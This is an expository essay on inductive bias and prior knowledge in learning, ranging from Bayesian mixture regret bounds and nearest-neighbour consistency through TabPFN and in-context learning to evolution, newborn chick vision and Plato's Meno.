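A hypothesis class either includes a rule or excludes it, but a prior can also treat a rule as unlikely. The penalty for doing so has a simple formula based on log loss, a standard score for forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, about 6.6 bits for 1/100, and zero for 1.

Consider a learner that predicts by averaging several hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability. Such an average is called a mixture. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of events is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to it. If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's probability is therefore at least w times that hypothesis's probability. Taking logarithms gives

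loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w).

The learner's regret is how much more it loses on a sequence than a chosen rival does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a one-line proof of the bound, which holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source. Regret against a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000 is never more than about 10 bits, even after a million predictions.

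Suppose a learner gives a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads and the rest to the hypothesis that it is fair. If the coin does always land heads, the learner considers the two hypotheses about equally likely after ten tosses and is 99.9 percent sure of the first after twenty. Its total loss will never exceed 10 bits.

A learner that gives "always heads" a weight of zero has no such protection, because log₂(1/w) grows without limit as w approaches zero. If it is certain that the coin is fair, it loses one bit per toss forever, the same as someone who knows nothing about the coin and gives even odds. Misplaced confidence can be worse than ignorance, since a learner that is 99 percent sure of tails on every toss loses 6.6 bits each time, and one that is completely certain of tails has an infinite loss at the first head.

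In the mushroom problem, the formula limits regret to 32 bits if the learner puts equal weight on all 3²⁰ conjunctions. The limit rises to 1,048,576 bits, one for each description, if the learner puts equal weight on all possible rules, and it could do as well by giving even odds on every new mushroom.

These bounds depend on a score that lets a learner hedge, and counting outright mistakes is stricter. If one yes-or-no hypothesis with weight 1/1000 is never wrong, a learner that always predicts the answer with more total weight makes at most nine mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if no hypothesis is perfect, Putnam's contrary sequence can make the learner wrong every time, even though either always guessing zero or always guessing one would be right at least half the time.

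### A method that works for every distribution

Some methods seem to refute premise 2. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a new item by a vote among the k most similar examples, and nobody has to supply a hypothesis class or a prior. Stone (1977) proved in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* that the error of suitable versions approaches the lowest any rule could achieve as the number of examples grows. Devroye and Gyorfi (1994), in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, credit Stone with first pointing out that such a guarantee can hold for essentially all distributions of the data. Statisticians call a method with this property universally consistent.

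The guarantee requires k, the number of neighbours that vote, to grow without limit as the number of examples n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k averages out random errors in the labels, and shrinking k/n restricts the vote to examples ever closer to the new item. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million.

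*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that the consistency of nearest neighbours is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because those theorems concern a fixed number of examples, while consistency concerns the limit as the number goes to infinity. Nearest neighbours will eventually do well on any distribution, but however many examples it has, there is some distribution on which it still does badly.

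There is also no limit to how long "eventually" may take. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that for any classification method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the method's error exceeds the best possible by more than those numbers at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence 1/log₂ n, for example, falls below 1 percent only after about 10³⁰ examples, and no method is guaranteed to improve even this fast on every distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress that the distribution stays the same at all those sample sizes, so the result does not depend on an adversary who changes the problem as the data grow.

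Restricting the possible rules can replace this open-ended wait with a definite rate. Bousquet and colleagues studied problems in which some rule in the class is right, or as nearly right as one likes, and proved that only three rates of learning are possible. The error falls exponentially for a finite class, and in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, for the class of all rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t". It can fall arbitrarily slowly for the class of all functions on an infinite domain such as the real line. Even the two faster rates include a constant that depends on the distribution, so knowing the rate is not always enough to work out how many examples a learner will need.

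Nearest neighbours also relies on an assumption, because someone has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose the learner measures similarity between mushrooms by counting the features on which they agree. After 250 random examples, the most similar example will typically differ from a new mushroom in four of the 20 features, any of which could decide whether it is edible. The learner needs about 50,000 examples before it can expect one that differs in at most one feature. If it had known that the rule was a conjunction, it would have had a good rule after the first 250.

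The guarantee also assumes that examples are independent draws from a single distribution. If they are not, nearest neighbours can fail even when each item is a number between 0 and 1. *Universal Online Learning* (2022) gives a sequence of such numbers on which the error rate of nearest neighbours approaches 100 percent, although other methods can learn from the same sequence.

### A lock with twenty steps

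So far the learner has received a label with every example. Learning by action can be much harder, because an agent may have to do many things right before it gets any sign of success.

Imagine a lock that opens after 20 correct turns, each either left or right. The person turning it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was correct. There are 2²⁰ sequences, so trying them one by one without repeats takes about 524,000 tries on average. Guessing at random and forgetting past attempts takes twice as many.

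If the person knows that exactly three of the turns are to the right, only 1,140 sequences remain, and the average falls to about 570 tries. If the lock instead clicks after every correct turn, the average is 11 tries, because each wrong turn uses up only one try and shows that the other direction is correct.

Halving the number of possible sequences halves the expected number of tries, whereas halving the number of possible rules in the mushroom problem saved only about seven examples. This is because a failed try rules out just one sequence, while a labelled mushroom can rule out a large share of the remaining rules. Prior knowledge therefore helps an agent that gets a reward only at the end far more than it helps a learner that gets labelled examples.

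Few real tasks give as little feedback as the lock, because partial success usually has some visible effect. But for a long time researchers trained many agents on a reward alone. Andrey Kurenkov criticised this practice in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 essay in The Gradient. He compared such an agent to a person who has never played any game and learns a board game knowing only the legal moves. After thousands of games, the person barely manages to win. Kurenkov argued that designers usually know what they want an agent to learn and could give it demonstrations or instructions. Real tasks can be harder than the lock in one respect, because an agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo, whereas a wrong turn never breaks the lock.

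### Removing what players know

People bring a great deal of knowledge to a new video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when players cannot use it. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game in several versions, each hiding some clue that people normally rely on, but kept the rules and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 players online and told them to finish quickly, without explaining the goal.

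| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Objects look like something misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
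| All these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Plain blocks hid what the objects were, so players could not recognise the key. In the original game nearly every player fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 reached the key first. The decoys also hid where the objects were, so players no longer knew which spots were worth exploring. When every platform looked different, players could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike, so finding out that one surface was solid did not help them recognise other solid surfaces.

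Dubey and colleagues concluded that general knowledge about objects and visual similarity matters more than specific knowledge, such as knowing that keys open doors. Their experiment only partly supports this, because some versions of the game removed several clues at once. Players already needed 4.3 minutes when objects appeared as plain blocks, and hiding those blocks among decoys added 3.4 minutes. Removing the look-alike clue added 2.9 minutes to a version that already took 4.7. In the hardest version, many players gave up even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average of 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

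Players also did worse with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, taking 1.8 minutes longer. In the misleading version, coins and ice cream replaced the spikes and the monster, while the key and the door looked dangerous. The delay resembles the harm from wrong certainty in the coin example. In another small game, a princess was visible and rewards were hidden. The 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

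Redrawing a game might make it visually harder for any learner, regardless of prior knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on smaller versions of the game, because the full game was too hard for the programs of the time. These versions gave a reward only at the end, like the lock. A3C, then a standard algorithm, was not close to solving them after 10 million steps, and neither was a systematic search. The researchers therefore used a program that its designers had biased towards exploration by making it also seek out situations it could not yet predict.

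This program finished in about 4 million actions, whereas people had needed about 3,000 for the small game in its original form and 6,500 in a redrawn version. Hiding the identity of objects, their positions or the look of platforms and ladders made no significant difference to the program, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to its convolutional network, which has a form of the look-alike assumption built in. This was one piece of prior knowledge that the program shared with people.

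### Giving programs a head start

If prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed, a program that has already learned something relevant should learn the next thing faster. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) tested this with words. An agent in a simulated room with two objects read an instruction such as "banana" and received a reward of 1 for picking the right object or −1 for the wrong one. When it learned from this reward alone, the agent showed no progress after millions of episodes. It learned once the designers also trained it to predict what it would see next and which words described the scene.

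The researchers then taught 20 new words for shapes to three groups of agents with the same design. One group already knew 20 other shape words, one knew only "ball" and "tv", and one had no earlier training. The agents that knew two words learned the new ones notably faster than the untrained agents. Two words is a very small vocabulary, so the benefit came mostly from having learned to see objects, move towards them and connect instructions with what they saw. The agents that knew 20 words learned faster still, which suggests that knowing words helps with learning more words.

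Hermann and colleagues reported the speeds as curves averaged over the best five of 16 training settings in each group, so their results are better evidence for the order of the three groups than for the exact size of the gaps. These agents are also small by current standards, and the experiment on players dates from 2018. A newer experiment combines the two designs by giving a program outside knowledge and then making that knowledge unusable.

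In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly. To choose which experiences an agent should learn from, they used a pretrained vision-language model, a network that had already learned about the world from images and text. The model scored short clips of the agent's behaviour by how meaningful they looked, and the agent then trained more often on the high-scoring clips.

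In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. On the largest map, agents with this help succeeded in 92 percent of test episodes, compared with 24 percent for agents that studied memories at random and 48 percent for agents that used the common method of favouring the memories they had predicted worst. On the smallest map, every method reached 100 percent, and the help only cut the training needed to match random study from 178,000 steps to 139,000. The help was more useful when the reward was harder to find, as we would expect from the lock example.

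Sharony and colleagues used the method of Dubey and colleagues to redraw the game, but only in the clips shown to the vision-language model. The agent's own input and the rules of the game stayed the same, so a change in visual difficulty could not affect the agent directly. When the researchers swapped the pictures so that traps looked like goals, learning slowed markedly. When they replaced the objects with random patterns, the agents did no better than those that favoured badly predicted memories, so the vision-language model helped only when it could recognise the objects.

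In each round of study, the agent chose at most half of the memories by score and drew the rest at random from everything it had stored. When the researchers removed the random share, the agent failed to solve the task. Drawing some memories at random works much like giving every hypothesis in a mixture a weight above zero, because an experience that the model wrongly scored as worthless can still influence what the agent learns.

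## How earlier learning supplies prior knowledge

The vision-language model could tell traps from goals because engineers had already trained it on images and text. According to premise 3, every useful bias comes from earlier learning. That learning may happen within one lifetime, when a learner applies what it learned from old tasks to a new one, or across generations, when natural selection shapes what an animal is born with.

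### Learning a bias from many tasks

A learner cannot get a reusable bias from a single task, because the best bias for one task is just its answer. For recognizing a handwritten 1, for example, the best bias is a recoding that picks out every image of a 1, which is useless for other characters. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) therefore assumed that a learner draws its tasks from an environment, a probability distribution over tasks. In a handwriting environment, one task might be to tell A from every other character, and another to tell B from the rest.

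The learner draws n tasks at random from an environment and sees m labelled examples of each. It also has a family of hypothesis classes, each a different bias. For each class, it finds the rule that best fits each task's examples and averages the errors over the n tasks. It then keeps the class with the lowest average error. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, this class will probably do about as well on new tasks from the same environment as it did on the first n.

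In a neural network, the bias can be a set of features. The lower layers turn each input into k numbers, the features, and all the tasks share these layers. Each task also has an output unit of its own, which combines the features using k + 1 weights. If the shared layers have W weights, the number of examples that Baxter's bound requires for each task grows in proportion to

k + 1 + W/n.

The formula follows because a network needs examples roughly in proportion to its number of weights. The n tasks share W weights and have k + 1 output weights each, so together they need about W + n(k + 1) examples. Dividing by n gives the number per task. An example from any task helps to set the shared weights, so each task needs fewer examples for those weights as tasks are added. The number needed for each task's own output weights stays the same.

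Suppose that the shared layers have 10,000 weights and produce ten features, and that one example per weight is enough. (The real bound has large constants, so only the proportions matter here.)

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,011 | 10,011 |
| 10 | 1,011 | 10,110 |
| 100 | 111 | 11,100 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 21,000 |

A learner that already has the right features needs only 11 examples for a new task. But it learned those features from thousands of examples of other tasks, so the total amount of data has not fallen.

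The number of examples saved depends on how much the tasks have in common. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias* (2019) shows that learning n tasks together can cut the examples needed per task by a factor of between 1 and n. The factor is close to n when the layers shared across tasks hold nearly all the weights, and close to 1 when the task-specific parts do. Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks whose units give only yes-or-no outputs, so with far fewer examples, any algorithm will fail on some set of n tasks.

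A small experiment in *Learning Model Bias* shows why one task is not enough. The inputs were strings of ten bits containing between one and four ones, and the right answer depended only on the number of ones. This allows 14 tasks, leaving out the two in which the answer is always the same. A network that learned one task from 131 examples got every string right, but its features did not distinguish strings with two, three or four ones, because that task did not require it. After five tasks with 31 examples each, the features separated the four kinds of string loosely, and after 13 tasks they separated them perfectly.

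Baxter's guarantee for new tasks is much more demanding than the one for old tasks. It requires a number of tasks proportional to W, or about 10,000 in the example above. Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are necessary, and suspected that a tighter analysis would require fewer. Fewer do seem to be enough in practice. In an experiment on Japanese writing, features with several hundred thousand weights, learned from only 400 characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

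The guarantee also applies only to the average error across tasks. If the chosen class has an average error of 2 percent over the environment, at most one new task in ten can have an error of 20 percent or more, but the error on those tasks could be very high.

A designer still has to choose the family of hypothesis classes, which Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. The learner has no bias to find if the family contains only the class of all functions, and nothing left to learn if it contains only the ideal class. Baxter argues that choosing a good family is often far easier than choosing a good bias, since the designer need only assume that some small set of features exists and train a large network to find them.

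The theorem also assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues show that without this assumption, even a thousand earlier tasks would give no information about the next one.

### Priors over priors

Statisticians had arrived at a similar idea through hierarchical Bayesian models, in which a learner is uncertain about its prior as well as its hypotheses. For example, a factory might fill bags with black and white marbles in one of two ways. Either it tosses a coin once per bag and fills the bag with a single colour, or it tosses a coin for every marble. The learner initially considers these equally likely. It then draws two marbles from each of five bags, and each pair matches. A matching pair of a given colour has probability 1/2 if bags have a single colour and 1/4 if they are mixed, so each bag doubles the odds in favour of single colours, which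 reach 32 to 1 after five bags. If the first marble from a sixth bag is black, the learner expects the next to be black with a probability of about 98 percent, compared with 75 percent had it seen no other bags. The learner has learned from the first five bags how much to conclude from one marble, though not which colour to expect in the sixth. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, notes that the Bayesian model and the one based on hypothesis classes share their central assumption, an environment of related problems.

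### Pretraining as learning a prior

Large language models learn in much the same way at a far greater scale. During pretraining, a model adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Each document is in effect a small task. Continuing a recipe takes different knowledge from continuing a court judgment or a computer program, and only the document's opening shows which kind of task it is. Because the same weights must serve for every document, they come to encode what many documents share, such as grammar and common facts.

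Engineers can use this prior knowledge by training the model a little further on examples of a new task. Users can also put the examples in the model's input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Someone who types "cat: chat, dog: chien, house:" will probably get "maison" back. The two pairs don't include that word, so the model must have learned it in earlier training. The pairs only indicate which task the user wants done.

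*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) describes in-context learning as the marble-bag calculation on a larger scale. In this account, pretraining gives the model a prior over kinds of document, and the examples in the input narrow it down to one kind. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered the models' accuracy, which suggests that models can rely mostly on their prior. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that this reliance varied with model size. When the examples had swapped labels, such as positive reviews marked as negative, small models tended to keep to the usual meanings, while large ones followed the swapped labels. Large models can therefore learn something from the input that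 contradicts their prior.

Baxter's theorem does not strictly cover these models, because it assumes that training tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and web pages are not collected that way. The resulting prior is also spread over billions of weights, where nobody can read it. It is easier to see how pretraining produces a prior when the designers know exactly where the training tasks came from.

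### A prior written as a generator

One example is the Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network (TabPFN), which predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease, given their test results. Tables are usually small, and the same number can mean very different things in different tables. For years, the best methods were decision trees that engineers fitted to each table separately.

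In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote their assumptions about tables into a program that generates artificial tables. The program picks a size and a level of difficulty, then creates a random network of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the network's starting points and passes them along the connections, where small neural networks, decision trees and other functions transform them and add noise. It then uses the values at some points as the table's columns and the values at another point as the target to predict. Finally, it distorts the values, for example by rounding some, and it can leave gaps in the table.

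The researchers generated around 100 million such tables, hid some of the target values in each and trained a single network to fill them in. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. Given a real table, the trained network predicts the missing values in one pass without changing its weights, so it learns each new table in context.

This training approximates Bayesian prediction, with the table-making program as the prior. If the hidden answer is "yes" in 70 percent of the invented tables with the same visible entries, a forecast of 70 percent has the lowest average log loss on those tables. Training with log loss therefore pushes the network towards 70 percent, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives to someone who believes the program made the table. The designers only need to be able to draw samples from the prior, without writing it as a formula.

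Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. On each table, the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0. Across 29 classification tables, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method with default settings. Tuning raised these averages to 0.952 and 0.822. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours. CatBoost still did better on some tables.

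TabPFN saw no real tables during pretraining, but it gained real-world knowledge through the generator that produced its training data. Zhang, Robinson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitra* that such models have shifted work in this field from designing networks to designing priors.

The designers of later versions learned what to add from the weaknesses of earlier ones and from real tables. Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, describes its additions to the generator in *TabPFN-3* (2026). An earlier version had struggled with rapid oscillations, so the designers improved the functions that produce them. They added spatial and temporal structure because many real tables contain locations or cover a period of time. They also added tasks in which the rows to predict lie outside the range of the known rows, because earlier training had mostly taught the model to fill in values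 between known ones. Real tables were also used in development. In one benchmark test of TabPFN-3, Prior Labs left out 26 datasets that had already been used to develop TabPFN-2 and a competing model.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with a generator tuned towards very wide tables, columns with many categories and rows that fall into groups. This version ranked first on the main benchmark, TabArena, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on large tables. They also did best on two harder kinds of problem, where the rows to predict came from a group missing from the known rows, such as a new hospital, or from a later time. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on these problems too.

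Changing the generator can matter as much as changing the network. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that a wider mix of invented data helped Amazon's table model adapt to new tables and rank first among single models on TabArena. But no generator suits every table. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that pretrained models did best as a family, while decision trees and tuned networks were highly competitive and often won when time or computing power was limited.

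### Natural selection as Bayesian updating

An animal's genes also carry a bias into its life, and natural selection changes that bias by a rule with the same form as Bayes' rule. Suppose a population contains several types of creature, and call a type's average number of surviving offspring its fitness. Then

new share of a type = old share × its fitness ÷ average fitness of the population.

Bayes' rule says that

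new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × probability it gave to the data ÷ overall probability of the data.

The starting population corresponds to the prior, and fitness to how well a hypothesis predicted the data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model based on functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range, like those in the earlier counting argument. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function for life. Each day, every creature receives one number as input and survives only if its function returns that same number. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has the right answers for those three inputs. But if the population started with every function in equal shares, selection has not improved the creatures' chances on a new input. If the fourth day's number is new, only one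 survivor in 19 will live through that day, the same fraction as on the first.

The result is very different if the population starts with a slight bias. Suppose 1 percent of the creatures compute f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. About 6 percent of the population survives the first day. The number of evenly spread creatures falls by a factor of 19 each day, so after three days about 98.6 percent of the survivors compute f(x) = x, and nearly 99 percent of all the survivors live through the fourth day. Selection works here because the population already had a useful bias, just as Bayesian updating relies on a prior.

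Real evolution departs from this model. A finite population lacks most possible types, and a missing type stays missing, however fit it would have been, unless a mutation creates it. Similarly, a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. Selection also favors traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, even when those traits make their judgments less accurate. A creature that often flees from harmless shadows may leave more offspring than one that judges every shadow correctly, so its inherited bias is knowledge about what worked in its ancestors' environment.

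Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, estimated how long evolution needs to produce a good learner. Raj hypothesized that any efficient learner must start with information specific to its goals, and that only evolutionary search can supply what is missing. Raj assumed that a program able to learn as much in 25 years as an average person does needs 400 million bits of such information, that evolution finds 30 bits per generation, and that a billion agents live at once. These assumptions give about 170 million years. The estimate is mainly useful for showing how much the time depends on the size of each step. If improvements came only in steps of 40 bits, the same population would need about 130 billion years, because the number of combinations to try doubles with each extra bit.

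### How learning can guide evolution

Evolution has particular trouble when a partly right design is no better than a wrong one. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated such a case and found that learning within a lifetime can help. Each simulated organism had 20 connections and gained an advantage only if all 20 were set correctly. If genes fixed every connection, about one design in a million would succeed and all the rest would do equally badly.

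Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed a gene to leave its connection open. In the first generation, each connection had a 25% chance of being set correctly at birth, a 25% chance of being set incorrectly and a 50% chance of being open. During its life, an organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its open connections, and it stopped when it found the right combination. An organism born with every connection set correctly could expect 20 times as many offspring as one that never found the combination, and one that found it by guessing got part of this advantage. Offspring inherited their parents' genes, but not the settings their parents had guessed.

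In a first generation of 1,000, only about three organisms have no wrong connections. One with ten right connections and ten open ones has a 62 percent chance of guessing the combination in its lifetime, and it can expect about eight times as many offspring as an organism that fails. With only five open connections, it can expect about 19 times as many. Each additional right gene helps a little because it shortens the search, so selection can favour partial solutions that would be worthless without learning.

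Over tens of generations, the wrong settings nearly disappeared from the simulated population and the right ones spread. Many connections stayed open, however. An organism with five open connections needs about 32 guesses on average, so it would have only about 3 percent more offspring if its genes set all five correctly. Once evolution had supplied enough prior knowledge to make the remaining learning quick, there was little selection pressure for more.

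The simulation depends on one piece of knowledge that Hinton and Nowlan gave every organism at the start, the ability to recognise the right combination. Without it, an organism would have kept guessing after finding the combination and lost the benefit. Real animals also rarely face problems in which getting 19 of 20 settings right is worth nothing, so the size of the effect in nature is uncertain.

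### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019) that animals rely much less on learning than most AI systems do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. They have had no time to learn these skills, so Zador concluded that evolution had built them into the brain's wiring.

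A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a list of its connections would take up a tiny part of its genome. Zador calls the limit on larger animals the genomic bottleneck. Their genomes must contain rules for building circuits, such as which kinds of neuron connect to which others, rather than a list of connections.

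This calculation limits how much detail animals can inherit, but not how much skill. A short rule can specify a very large circuit if the circuit is regular, as a convolutional network is. Researchers don't yet know whether circuits that perform a task well can be regular enough for a short rule to specify.

Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They gave each unit in a large network a binary label, and trained a much smaller network to take the labels of two units and return the weight of the connection between them. The small network represents the genome, and the large one represents the brain. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to another 1,000 has a million weights. Ten bits are enough to label each unit, so a small network with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output could generate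 the whole layer from about 1,100 weights, roughly 900 times fewer.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the wiring of several standard kinds of network by several orders of magnitude, using a small network that could regenerate it. Before any further training, the regenerated network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. On complex problems, but not simple ones, networks that started from compressed wiring also learned new tasks and datasets better. The researchers suggest that compression leaves room only for simple circuits, which then adapt more easily, much as a small hypothesis class needs fewer examples than a large one. The experiment shows that a short description can encode a useful skill. However, the researchers trained the small network by calculating how each change would affect the error, which natural selection cannot do, so the experiment does not show that animal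 genomes encode skills in this way.

### Newborn chicks and neural networks

One way to find out what an animal inherits is to control everything it sees from birth. Justin Wood and colleagues do this with chicks, which can walk as soon as they hatch and will follow the first prominent moving thing they see, a process called imprinting. In *Newborn Chickens Generate Invariant Object Representations at the Onset of Visual Object Recognition* (2013), Wood raised chicks in chambers whose walls were video screens, where the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned through a limited range of angles. When the chicks later had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one, they could recognise their object from new angles.

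In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether the chicks' success shows that they are born knowing how objects look from different sides. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around, and trained neural networks on those images alone. The networks used transformers, an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. Without any labels, they learned to treat images close together in time as similar. They solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

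The ability to recognise an object from new angles therefore need not be inborn. But the researchers had supplied the rule that images close together in time belong together, which reflects the fact that objects do not suddenly turn into other objects. Chicks seem to rely on a similar assumption. Wood and Wood reported in 2018 that chicks learned to recognise an object from new angles if they were raised seeing it change smoothly, but not if they saw it change abruptly.

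The networks also did not have to decide what to look at or follow, as a chick must. Vallortigara and colleagues found in 2005 that chicks hatched in darkness, with no visual experience, prefer dots that move like a walking animal to dots that move at random. This preference is useful knowledge because the first moving animal a chick meets in the wild is usually its mother. The chick experiments therefore suggest that evolution supplies a way of learning and some idea of what to learn about, while experience supplies the details of particular objects.

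### A cortex without inborn content

Steven Byrnes, who hypothesizes that most of the human brain learns from scratch, holds a strong version of this view. He argues that the cortex has no inborn content, such as a stored idea of a face. He places inborn content mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, older and much smaller regions that control reflexes and drives such as hunger. On this view, a chick's preference for things that move like animals would come from these older regions, which direct its attention to its mother while the rest of the brain learns what she looks like.

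Similarities across the cortex support Byrnes's view. Areas that handle sight, hearing and touch have broadly similar layers and cell types, as one would expect if they ran much the same learning procedure on different inputs. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. The input evidently shaped much of what that cortex came to do.

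The cortex also seems to have some structure before it receives any input from the outside world. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens that responded to lines at particular angles, even though the kittens had never seen patterns. If genes had wired these cells directly, this would count against Byrnes. But in many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and the visual cortex could learn from them. The genes would then supply training data as well as a learning rule, much as TabPFN's designers train it on invented tables.

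Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of an animal's skill is wired in at birth, but the genomic bottleneck is consistent with either view. A genome that cannot list the connections of the cortex may contain compact rules that build skilled circuits, or it may leave most of the connections to learning. Either way, the animal starts life with a bias that evolved over earlier generations.

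## Where the chain of earlier learning ends

A chick inherits its bias from generations of birds that survived, and selection among those birds worked only because their ancestors already had a useful bias. Each useful bias seems to require an earlier one, but life on Earth had a beginning, and so did learning. If the first learner had a useful bias, it had not learned that bias, and premise 3 is false as it stands. If it had none, it could not have learned anything. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone knew about evolution.

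### Plato and the slave boy

In Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Socrates restates the question as a dilemma in which nobody needs to look for what they already know, and nobody can look for what they do not know, because they would not know what to look for.

Socrates answers that the soul has lived many times and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is really recollection. To demonstrate this, he questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, whose area is four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but sees that this gives an area of 16. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates then puts four such squares together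 and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a new square. It contains half of each original square, so its area is four times two, or eight. The boy agrees that the diagonal is the side they were looking for. Since nobody has taught him geometry in this life, Socrates concludes that he learned it at some other time.

The boy gets a lot of help, because Socrates draws the diagonals and most of his questions need only a yes. But the demonstration also answers Meno well. The boy cannot produce the right length, but he can see that areas of 16 and 9 are not 8. We can look for something as long as we can recognise it, which takes much less than knowing it. The organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation searched in the same way, since they could recognise the right combination without being born with it.

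Recollection does not explain where the knowledge came from, however. If the soul learned geometry in an earlier life, Meno can ask how it learned it then. Socrates also suggests that the soul has always had the knowledge, which avoids the question only by giving up the idea that the soul ever learned it. He admits he is not sure of everything he has said, and insists only that people are better off for inquiring.

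### Aristotle's inborn capacity

Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* opens with a rule much like premise 3, that all instruction "given or received by way of argument proceeds from pre-existent knowledge." Aristotle replies to Meno that a person can know something in one sense and not in another. A student who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles already knows this, in a general way, about a triangle they have not yet seen. When the student recognises a particular figure as a triangle, the general knowledge becomes knowledge of that figure. Hypothesis classes allow a similar distinction. A learner restricted to straight lines has f(x) = x among its possible answers from the start, but needs data to pick it out.

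The same book describes a regress of proofs. To know something by proof, we have to know the premises, and they seem to need proofs too. According to Aristotle, some people concluded that nobody can have scientific knowledge, because the proofs either go on forever or stop at unproved premises. Others thought that proofs could be circular. Aristotle objected that a circular proof shows only that if A is true then A is true, and that anything can easily be proved that way. He held that people know some basic truths without proof.

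He then had to explain how people come to know them. He thought it would be strange for people to have such precise knowledge from birth without noticing, and by his own rule they cannot acquire it from nothing. He concluded that people are instead born with the capacity for sense perception. In some animals, perceptions persist as memories, many memories of the same thing form an experience, and general ideas grow out of experience. He compared this to a fleeing army that re-forms after one soldier makes a stand, then another.

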